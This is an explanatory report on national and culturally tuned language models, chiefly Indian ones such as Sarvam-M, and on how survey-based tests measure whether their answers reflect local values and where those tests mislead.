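# National and culturally tuned language models: whether they hold values of their own

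## What national language models are and how their values can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to answer questions, translate and write. A national model is a language model built mainly by domestic institutions and presented as serving one country, region or culture. Governments, companies and language communities in India, Japan, the Gulf states, South Korea, Europe, Africa and China have such projects. Officials and vendors often call these models "sovereign", and many developers promise local values as well as local knowledge.

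National models are meant partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and partly to prevent cultural sameness. A handful of companies, most of them American, make the assistants that much of the world uses, and they train them mainly on English text. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the English share of the training data at roughly 92 to 95 per cent for two American models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3. If people in Lagos, Osaka and Riyadh all ask the same few systems how to discipline a child or care for an ageing parent, they may all get advice based on one society's assumptions. Supporters of national models say that local models prevent this. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these projects need, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's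 intelligence, your common sense, your history".

There is some evidence that leading American language models default to their own idea of American norms, which differs from what Americans themselves report. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four of these models to rate how acceptable various everyday behaviours are, first for 90 named societies and then with no society named. In three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, on which the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies for closeness.

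It is harder to say whether a home-built model escapes that default, partly because people mean different things by the term. Chae and colleagues searched policy reports, industry memos and interviews and found no agreed definition, so they wrote one with three conditions. First, a domestic company or institution does most of the development, usually with public money or in line with a national AI plan. Second, the training data is local, or the developer has selected it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third, someone presents the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. The definition is broad enough to include Mistral's models from France and Alibaba's Qwen from China, both of which have large international followings. It does not require a model's answers to reflect local values, so a model can meet all three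 conditions and still answer value questions as Llama does.

### How developers build them

Developers train most assistants in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. This produces a base model that is fluent and well informed but has no particular tendency to help users. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and answers so that it behaves as an assistant. Preference tuning makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people, or another model, rate higher. Opinions can enter at every stage, through the text, the example answers and the raters' preferences.

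Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied the later stages of training under controlled conditions. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. From these they built eleven training sets, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters on them. On questions covered in training, the models that answered directly were more one-sided than their training data. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced this effect.

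How easily a leaning could be undone depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, the technique behind instruction tuning, returned a model to neutral from any starting point when the examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the model close to where it started when the examples were balanced. Leanings also survived distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. The tests covered American groups and a few hundred questions, so extending the results to whole countries is a guess. The results are still relevant because many national models are built on another developer's model or trained on text generated by one.

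Developers have four routes to a national model, and the main difference between them is how much foreign material stays inside.

- Training from scratch starts from randomly initialised parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The developer chooses all the text, and pays for all the computing.
- Continued pretraining takes an existing base model and trains it further on large amounts of new text, usually in the target language. The starting point is normally an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and modify.
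- Fine-tuning alone leaves out the extra reading and applies only instruction tuning or preference tuning to a foreign model. It is cheap, and it changes the manner of the answers more than the stock of knowledge behind them.
- Localisation by the vendor leaves the work to the foreign company, which adjusts its own product for a country. Such a product fails the first condition of Chae and colleagues, since nobody domestic developed it, but a government that wants local answers may well consider it.

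Chae and colleagues examined both models built from scratch and models adapted from existing ones. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, and Exaone, from LG, were built from scratch and trained mainly on large collections of Korean text. Typhoon-Llama3, from the Thai group SCBX, and Nordic-Llama3, from the research centre AI Sweden, are versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on Thai or Nordic text. Building a model from scratch on local text may not give it local values. Naous and colleagues (2024), whom Chae and colleagues cite, found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic. One plausible reason is that much of the text in any large language is translated or about other places.

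### Four claims that need separate tests

The claim that a model "understands our culture" can mean at least four things. The weakest is fluency, which means the model reads and writes the language well. Cultural knowledge is more demanding and means it correctly answers questions about a society's customs, history and norms. Chae and colleagues tested this with questions from naturalisation, school and civil-service examinations, such as which of four festivals was not among the great holidays of Joseon-era Korea. Foreign models beat the homegrown one in several of the six countries studied. Value alignment with a population is separate from knowledge and means the model's own answers to value questions resemble that population's answers. A model may correctly report that most people in a country think religion very important, yet give a secular answer when the question doesn't mention the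 country. The fourth meaning is what researchers call steerability, the ability to adopt a value profile on request. For example, a user asks for the view of a Thai farmer and gets something a Thai farmer might say.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, passes the first test and does poorly on value alignment. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put 144 opinion questions to eight models and had each model state what percentage of answers should fall on each option. They then compared those percentages with real survey results from 66 countries and regions. The score for one question is

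1 − WD / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to travel. Suppose a country splits evenly between options 1 and 4 of a four-point question, while a model puts everything on option 2. Half the probability must move one step and half must move two, so the distance is 1.5 and the score is 0.5. The average over all questions gives a model's score for a country, with 1 as a perfect match.

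DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well, but when prompted in English with no further instruction, its answers were closer to American opinion (a score of 0.897) than to Chinese opinion (0.817). Its score against Chinese opinion rose to 0.850 when it was asked in Chinese, and to 0.883 when it was also asked to answer as a person from China. GPT-5, an American model, came slightly closer to Chinese opinion than DeepSeek-R1 did in both languages, but the margins were too small to support a ranking. Asking a model for percentages also partly tests its knowledge of public opinion, so a model that has read Chinese survey results could score well without leaning toward those views when it gives advice.

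Knowledge and steerability are just as easy to confuse. In one experiment in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), models chose a restaurant tip. When the researchers added that the restaurant was in Japan, where tipping at all is rude, the models tipped slightly less. The tips alone don't show whether the models lacked this fact or failed to act on it.

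### The surveys and tests

Most research on value alignment takes its questions from social science, most often from the World Values Survey. The survey covers religion, politics, family and ethics, and has run seven waves since 1981, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country. Its organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of a country's people speak as their first. The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condenses such answers into two axes. One runs from traditional or sacred values to secular ones, and the other from survival and obedience to self-expression and personal autonomy. Each country is plotted as a point on the map, and a model's answers can be plotted the same way.

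A second set of questions comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. OpinionQA uses Pew's surveys of Americans, so a model's answers can be compared with those of groups within the United States. Liu, Xu and colleagues took the questions for their training experiment from it. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede described national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. His questionnaire, the Value Survey Module, has 24 questions and published averages for more than 100 countries.

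Tests of customs and etiquette measure knowledge, because one can check the answers against what people in a society say. Eriksson and colleagues used the most extensive one, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked the models to predict each society's average rating. The models' estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages, calculated separately for each scenario, averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write about those differences.

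Asking in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a similar result for Hofstede's dimensions. The profiles that models produced for different countries were close together near the middle of almost every dimension, far from the survey values.

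A national model that knew its own region in detail would have something to add here. However, Eriksson and colleagues could not determine whether the differences are missing because the information is missing or because the prompts fail to bring it out. Local training data would fix the first problem and better prompting would fix the second, at very different costs.

### How far the results can be trusted

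The surveys were designed for people, and much of what they measure in a language model comes from the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied two things that should not matter: whether the options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. The typical difference between countries in the human data was a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than that. A researcher who used only one version could have mistaken an effect of format for a national difference.

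How a model generates its answer matters as much. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four smaller models with World Values Survey data, measuring the average squared gap between model answers and national averages. By this measure, Britain and the United States differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral's model reasoned first and Libovický drew repeated random samples of its answers, it was 0.022 from the United States and resembled a Western country. When it reasoned first but always took the most likely next word, the distance was 0.188 and it resembled no country in the comparison.

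Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely than average to hold certain views about working mothers. The Mistral setup with the best average agreement had a pattern of correlations that differed from the American pattern much more than any two human populations' patterns differed from each other. A model can therefore agree well with a population on individual questions while giving a combination of answers that no actual public holds.

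Some of the apparent profile may be nothing more than a habit of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's answer to a question as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait under study, and b is a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the question. The value of k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things", where agreement signals more of the trait, and −1 for "I keep my cool", where it signals less. A real trait pushes the two answers in opposite directions and a bias pushes both the same way. Half the difference between the two kinds of answer, added to the midpoint, therefore estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. On a standard personality questionnaire the bias accounted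 for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between 56 models. Larger and commercial models showed less of it, but it did not vanish. Personality scales are not value surveys, though a value survey whose statements mostly point one way has no defence against the same problem.

Forced-choice questions are another source of invented opinions. An earlier study used questions with only two options and reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-point scale and again found unequal preferences, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already found that models' answers to a popular political quiz changed when they were not forced to pick an option,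 when they were forced in a different way, when the wording changed, and when they could reply at length. The last case is closest to how people use the models.

Results on steerability also conflict. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that prompting in a country's language brought models closer to its opinion in over 82 per cent of their comparisons. Khan and colleagues instructed models to answer as people from 15 countries. They found that with a standard instruction, the models' answers were about six times as far from any human population's as those populations' answers were from one another, and with an optimised instruction about twice as far. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Percentages spread over several options resemble a survey result, while a single choice on a four-point scale can be far from a national average, because averaging many people's answers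 pulls the result towards the middle.

Some comparisons are still useful despite these results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, several of them Russian, on 224 short dilemmas based on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. The share of secular and self-expressive choices ranged from 0.573 when a model had to act for someone to 0.797 when it judged another person's behaviour. But the order of the models was more consistent than chance across roles, topics, English and Russian, and different degrees of randomness in the output. Rankings under identical conditions therefore seem more reliable than any single score, at least at the extremes. In the middle, the Russian model T-Lite moved from 19th place to 4th between roles. The secular or self-expressive choice was also listed second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it, and they never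 reversed the order in the main run, so a model that tends to pick the second option would appear secular or self-expressive. No people took the test, so it cannot show which population a model's answers resemble.

Measuring a model's values accurately would not settle whose values count as the nation's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with the individual answers of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. People with more education and higher incomes agreed with the models more, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians agreed less than Protestants. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in agreement between individuals, at least as much as fifteen social characteristics together, and differences in social make-up did not account for the gaps between countries. But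 for most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about abstract personal values, as opposed to current political topics. A developer who promises "national values" therefore has to decide whether that means personal values or views on current politics.

Comparing models with a national average also favors those that answer near the midpoint of the scale, because the midpoint is never far from anyone's answer. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement with Europeans and was one of two models with a marked tendency to answer at the midpoint. The opposite failure is to caricature a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model can match a group's average by giving every member the same typical opinion. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found signs of this on corruption and religion, where models matched the direction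 of a population's consensus but seemed to exaggerate its strength.

A sound test of a national model has to deal with all of this. It should ask each question in several wordings and in both option orders, in the national language and in English. It should include statements worded for and against a position, a neutral option, and open-ended requests of the kind users make. Libovický recommends letting the model reason first, drawing dozens of samples and reporting more than one measure of distance. The model's answers should be compared with the full spread of human answers, broken down by region, religion, class or language. Preferably, these should not come only from the World Values Survey, whose questions and published results are very likely in the training data of today's models. Khan and colleagues add that researchers should register their plans in advance, as social scientists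 do, because so many defensible choices lead to different results.

Two comparisons matter most for the claim that a model has values of its own. First, the national model's answers should be closer to its population's than those of leading foreign models given the same prompts, and the difference should be larger than changing the order of the answer options would produce. Second, an adapted model's answers should be closer to the population's than those of the base model it was built from. Otherwise, its agreement with the population may have come from the foreign base.

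## India: six Indian models tested against national opinion

Researchers have compared Indian models with foreign ones, and adapted models with the models they came from. Most of the evidence concerns small models adapted from foreign ones. The newer Indian models, which their makers say they trained from scratch, have had far less testing.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its models

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in February 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion. According to Mint's *India’s big AI test is here*, one of the mission's central goals is to fund language models built, trained and deployed entirely within India, on Indian data. The government invited proposals in January 2025 and had received more than 550 by April. Winning teams get support that includes access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train language models.

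The government's first choice to build a homegrown generative AI platform was Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* reported that the company would receive 4,000 GPUs for six months. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder, promised citizens an AI that "feels familiar, not foreign". However, the company adapted its best-studied model, Sarvam-M, from Mistral Small, an open-weight French model with 24 billion parameters. The M stands for Mistral. In its model card, Sarvam AI nevertheless describes the model as having "a character that authentically reflects and emphasizes Indian cultural values". Sarvam AI's description also appears on AIKosh, the government's repository of AI models.

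Sarvam AI launched Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B at a summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on computers that the Mission provided. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also describes them as pretrained from scratch. At the launch, the chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, went further, and Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency." His claim is untrue of Sarvam-M and not quite true of the new models, since the company took fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, though it produced the answers itself.

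Sarvam trained these models from scratch, but not only on Indian text. The smaller model learned from 16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger from 12 trillion. The data covered code, the general web, mathematics, specialised reference material and multilingual text, with synthetic data in every category. Sarvam says it devoted "a substantial portion" of the training budget to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but gives no figure. For safety training, its staff wrote an internal specification of how the models should behave, "inspired by public frontier model constitutions", the documents in which leading AI companies set out the behaviour they want. Some of the values in these models may therefore come from foreign documents, even though all the training took place in India.

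BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium of universities under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, makes the most explicit promise about culture. Palak Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, reported that it won 989 crore rupees (9.89 billion), the largest grant in its round. BharatGen pretrained its 2.9-billion-parameter language model, Param-1, on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the principal investigator, listed "Indianness" among the project's three aims, by which he meant building in Indian languages, culture and perspectives. Shinde (2025), in *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*, described a team, then working in Madhya Pradesh, that pursues this aim by asking publishers and radio stations for local material instead of relying on text from the web.

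The latest model is Chariot-1, which Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched on 25 November 2026 (Gupta, 2026, *India’s AI Push*). CIOL's *IndiaAI Mission-Backed Chariot Launches Indigenous Foundation Models for Indian Languages* gives the language model's size as 11 billion parameters. The company says it pretrained the model from scratch in India. Its main claims are about efficiency. It says, for example, that a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by up to 2.5 times compared with OpenAI's system. The closest reference to culture in the ministry's statement, reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), is a mention of India's "societal requirements".

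### How Sarvam-M got its Indian character

Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes in unusual detail how the company tried to give a foreign model local values. The company started with 11.5 million example requests from public collections and narrowed them to 3.7 million in English. It translated about a third of these into ten Indian languages, with 28 per cent of the translations in Hindi and 8 per cent in each of the others. Half of the translations used the native script, and the rest used Roman letters or mixed in English, as Indians often do in daily life. To translate them, the company used small versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained under the supervision of language experts.

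To find a model to answer the requests, Sarvam compared three foreign ones. DeepSeek-R1, from China, gave the best answers in formal Indian languages when it reasoned in English first. Much of Sarvam-M's assistant training data therefore pairs questions translated from English with machine-written answers, a method that developers in the Gulf also use.

Sarvam then carried out what it calls character training. It used Llama 3.3 to search the examples for political, national or racial bias, and about 0.5 per cent were flagged. One of these answered a question about redrawing American electoral districts by explaining China's principle of non-interference in other countries' affairs. Sarvam replaced the flagged answers, partly with the help of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had altered to remove such bias. Sarvam also used Llama to pick out the requests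 for which Indian context mattered, about 5 per cent of the total, and generated new answers to them with a prompt that asked for an Indian slant. One of these requests was for a career plan for Sarah, a hospitality worker who wants to move into technology.

The "Indian cultural values" come from roughly one in twenty training examples, which an American model chose. The notion of what counts as Indian came from the staff who wrote the prompts and from what the answering models had already learned. None of these steps used data on what Indians believe.

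The company reports that the training greatly improved scores on two tests in Indian languages, neither of which measures values. On MILU, a test of understanding in Indian languages, the score rose from 0.59 for Mistral Small to 0.75 for Sarvam-M. On school mathematics in Indian languages written in Roman letters, it rose from 0.44 to 0.82.

### Four tests and a writing study

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) asked whether training or fine-tuning a model on Indian languages for Indian users brings it closer to Indian culture. They compared six of these "Indic" models (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) with six global models (Mistral 3.1, Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Gemma, Aya and GPT-4o). Sarvam-M is the largest Indic model, and the others have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Four of the Indic models are adaptations of models in the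 global group.

Two of the tests concern values. In one, the models answered the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers asked each question 100 times, using ten different introductory instructions, and told the models not to abstain. They plotted each model on the map alongside the countries. The other test used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans give clearly different answers.

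The remaining two tests concern customs. CulturalBench is a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, from which the researchers used 46 questions about India, such as which god Hindus worship as a monkey, and 20 about the United States. In NormAd, the models read a short scene and judge whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. Sarah, for example, starts eating with her left hand at dinner in a friend's home. The models judged each scene with three amounts of help: the name of the country, the country with a relevant value (respect for hygiene in dining), and the rule itself. The paper reports 29 Indian scenes but gives two figures for the American ones, 42 and 49.

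The researchers asked the questions in English by default. They also tried telling the model it was an average person in the country concerned, translating the question into Hindi, and translating both the question and the formatting instructions. Most models followed Hindi instructions so badly that the fully translated version has results only for the opinion questions. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers varied the order of the options, which deals with one of the format effects that Khan and colleagues found.

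The writing study had 115 Indian participants, recruited online. Each wrote about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for a holiday. Twenty-four wrote unaided, 36 had inline suggestions from GPT-4o, and 29 had inline suggestions from Sarvam-M. The other 26 also had suggestions from Sarvam-M, with an added instruction that the user was Indian.

### Scoring a model's opinions

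For the opinion questions, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to each option and treated these probabilities as percentages in a poll, instead of having the models write answers. They could not get the probabilities for GPT-4o, so this test covers eleven models. The method also doesn't let a model reason before answering, and Libovický's results suggest that reasoning can matter a good deal.

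The similarity between two sets of answers, P and Q, is

Sim(P, Q) = 1 − √JSD(P, Q)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one averages P and Q option by option to get a mixture M, measures how far each of them is from M, and takes the mean:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

With logarithms to base 2, the similarity runs from 0, when the two groups never choose the same option, to 1, when their answers are identical. The paper's Cultural Alignment Differential (CAD) is the model's similarity to India minus its similarity to the United States. The normalised score divides this by the room there is to differ:

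nCAD = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Dividing by the distance between the two countries makes questions comparable, because a small lean means more where the countries nearly agree than where they are far apart. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distances from the two countries cannot differ by more than the distance between the countries. The score therefore runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian).

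Suppose that on a yes-or-no question Indians split 90 to 10, Americans 30 to 70, and the model 40 to 60. The average of the two countries is 60 to 40. India's divergence from that average is 0.326 and America's is 0.265, and the mean of the two is 0.296. Its square root, 0.544, is the distance between the countries, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.46. The same steps give a similarity of 0.54 between the model and India, and 0.91 between the model and the United States. The differential is 0.54 − 0.91 = −0.37. Dividing it by the distance between the countries gives a score of about −0.69, a strong American lean.

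The score shows which of the two countries a model is closer to, but not how close it is to either. A model that resembles both countries equally scores 0, and so does one that is equally far from both.

### Whose opinions the Indian models share

With default prompting, no model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards the United States, and the other three Indian models were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's normalised score was about −0.22, slightly further towards the United States than Mistral's.

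One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In the Indian survey, 30 per cent of respondents answered "very good" and 23 per cent "somewhat good", while 63 per cent in the American survey answered "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad", and Llama 3.1 put 99 per cent. A developer might well prefer that answer to the Indian one, but a model that gives it does not reflect the Indian public's view. Sarvam-M was also closer to the American result on how much Iran's government endangers world peace, where a developer has less reason to overrule the public. It put 48 per cent on "a great danger", compared with 51 per cent of American respondents and 13 per cent of Indian ones.

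Prompting made little difference. Telling the models to answer as an average person from the country moved the normalised score by 0.02 on average, and asking entirely in Hindi moved it by 0.06. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned significantly towards India, but only by 7 and 4 per cent of the possible maximum, respectively.

The paper claims that an American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any Indian model. The researchers reached this conclusion by comparing each model's distance from India on the map with that of the United States. With default prompting, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States was. No model, Indian or global, landed in India's quarter of the map, which combines traditional values with an emphasis on survival. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western societies on self-expression, while Gajendra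 was close to India on self-expression but nearer to Western societies on tradition.

The claim fails for Sarvam-M under some of the other prompts, where the model came closer to India than the United States is. This barely supports the case for Indian training, because Mistral, the model Sarvam-M was built from, was closer still. Sarvam-M also remained nearer to the United States than to India under every prompt. Asking in Hindi brought the Indian models 18 per cent closer to India on average, but the researchers attribute this to a general move towards the United States that incidentally reduced the distance to India. The "American respondent" is a national average on two axes, computed from ten questions, and individual Americans vary widely around it.

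The claim fails on the 94 opinion questions even with default prompting. The American and Indian publics have an average similarity of 0.48 on these questions. In the raw figures in the paper's appendix, four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than that: Nanda (0.54), Airavata (0.58), Aryabhatta (0.59) and Gajendra (0.61). Sarvam-M (0.44) and Krutrim-2 (0.35) were further away. The five global models in this test scored between 0.23 and 0.47, so the Indian models were closer on average. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that Indian models align no better than global ones.

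That advantage may mean little, because vague answers can produce it. A weak model that barely distinguishes between the options will seem moderately close to everyone. In the worked example above, a model that split its answer evenly among the options would have a similarity of 0.62 to India, higher than the model with an actual view and much higher than the American public. Airavata seems to fit this pattern. Its similarity was 0.58 to Indian opinion and 0.58 or 0.59 to American opinion under all four prompts, and it did little better than chance on the etiquette test.

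### Adapted models against their bases

All twelve models did better on the American knowledge questions than on the Indian ones, but the 20 American questions may be easier. Comparing an adapted model with its base avoids this problem, since both answer the same questions. The table gives the results with default prompting, and its first three columns of figures show the share of correct answers.

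| Base → adapted model | Knowledge of India | Knowledge of the US | Indian etiquette, given only the country | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
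| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

Three of the four adapted models scored lower than their base models on knowledge of India, and Aryabhatta scored slightly higher. Sarvam-M's drop from 0.81 to 0.79 equals about one question out of 46. Agarwal and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, which is possible only if the test counts the 120 repetitions of each question as separate observations. Repeating questions measures how consistently a model answers, but the sample of Indian culture is still only 46 questions. It is safest to conclude that Sarvam's training added no measurable knowledge of India.

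The etiquette result is harder to dismiss. Sarvam-M judged 35 per cent of the Indian scenes correctly, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while Mistral got 61 per cent right. In one scene, Emily passes the salt with her left hand at a gathering in India. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M judged it fine. Part of the loss seems to come from applying rules, not just knowing them, because Sarvam-M also scored lower than Mistral when the question stated the rule (0.64 against 0.78).

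All four adapted models were closer than their base models to Indian opinion, but also to American opinion. Sarvam-M moved slightly more toward American opinion than toward Indian opinion. More evenly spread answers would move a model closer to both.

Sarvam built Sarvam-M from Mistral's raw base model, which OpenRouter's *Sarvam-M* identifies as Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503. The researchers compared it with Mistral's finished assistant instead, because their tests require a model that follows instructions. They argue that the comparison is still fair for knowledge because instruction tuning adds no new facts. Its fairness is less clear for values and etiquette, because the results compare Sarvam's way of making an assistant with Mistral's and do not isolate what Sarvam's training changed.

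The models did worse when asked about India in Hindi. Sarvam-M's accuracy on the Indian knowledge questions fell from 0.79 to 0.55, and Mistral's fell from 0.81 to 0.58. GPT-4o produced the translations and its own score also fell, so poor translation may explain some of the loss.

### Help with writing

Sarvam-M's suggestions made people's essays very slightly more like unaided Indian writing than GPT-4o's did. The researchers used an OpenAI program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how close each essay was to those that Indians had written without AI. The average similarity was 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.559 with GPT-4o. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the analysis accounts for differences between topics but not for each person having written four essays, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers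 also give no figure for how similar the unaided essays were to one another, which would show how much room for improvement there was.

For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

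When the instructions stated that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian. The descriptions stayed generic, such as "spices that tell a story" for food and "vibrant and joyful" for festivals. The essays were not significantly closer to unaided writing than those written with the ordinary Sarvam-M. Although the researchers judged the descriptions themselves, and another reader might find some of them harmless, the instruction clearly changed the model's choice of examples more than its descriptions of them.

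### Why the training changed so little

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Most of the web text used to train a base model comes from Western users, and the Indian data added later is small by comparison and often translated. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages, which kept any American views it contained, and added little that Indians had written. One of the few native sources was a set of about 6,000 Hindi articles from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides.

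If they are right, training from scratch will help only if the text changes as well. Krutrim-2 is weak evidence for this. An Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, yet its answers were closer to American opinion (0.46) than to Indian opinion (0.35). On the Indian knowledge questions it scored 0.73, no better than Llama 3.1, a smaller American model. But one model of uncertain origin is not enough to show that the text is responsible, and nobody in this study tested the effect of changing it. The later stages of training could also be responsible. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that leanings survive distillation, and Sarvam-M was trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

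### Other tests, and the newer models

Sarvam-M does better on a test from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which runs the Mission. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), it scored 60 per cent on Indian cultural knowledge, against 30 for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 and 20 for Gemma 2. But each model answered only five questions, and the gap between Sarvam-M and the lowest scorer was not statistically significant. The questions cover the constitution, history, public health, farm policy and state government, which have little to do with the customs in CulturalBench. The ministry did not test Mistral, so the result cannot show whether Sarvam's training raised the score.

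*BharatBBQ* (2025) measures how often a model falls back on stereotypes about Indian social groups. Across eight languages, Sarvam-M's bias scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, an improvement on the 0.29 to 0.46 of an earlier Sarvam model, Sarvam-1. These scores don't measure agreement with Indian opinion. Reducing bias can even conflict with matching public opinion, since a model that matched it exactly would reproduce the public's prejudices.

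Sarvam AI has withdrawn Sarvam-M, the model with the most evidence, from its programming interface and directs customers to Sarvam-105B. For its main Indian-language test of the newer model, the company translated 110 English prompts on general chat, science, mathematics and coding into 22 languages. Claude Opus 4 supplied the reference answers and Gemini 3 judged the results. Sarvam-105B won 90 per cent of its comparisons with other models on measures such as fluency and usefulness.

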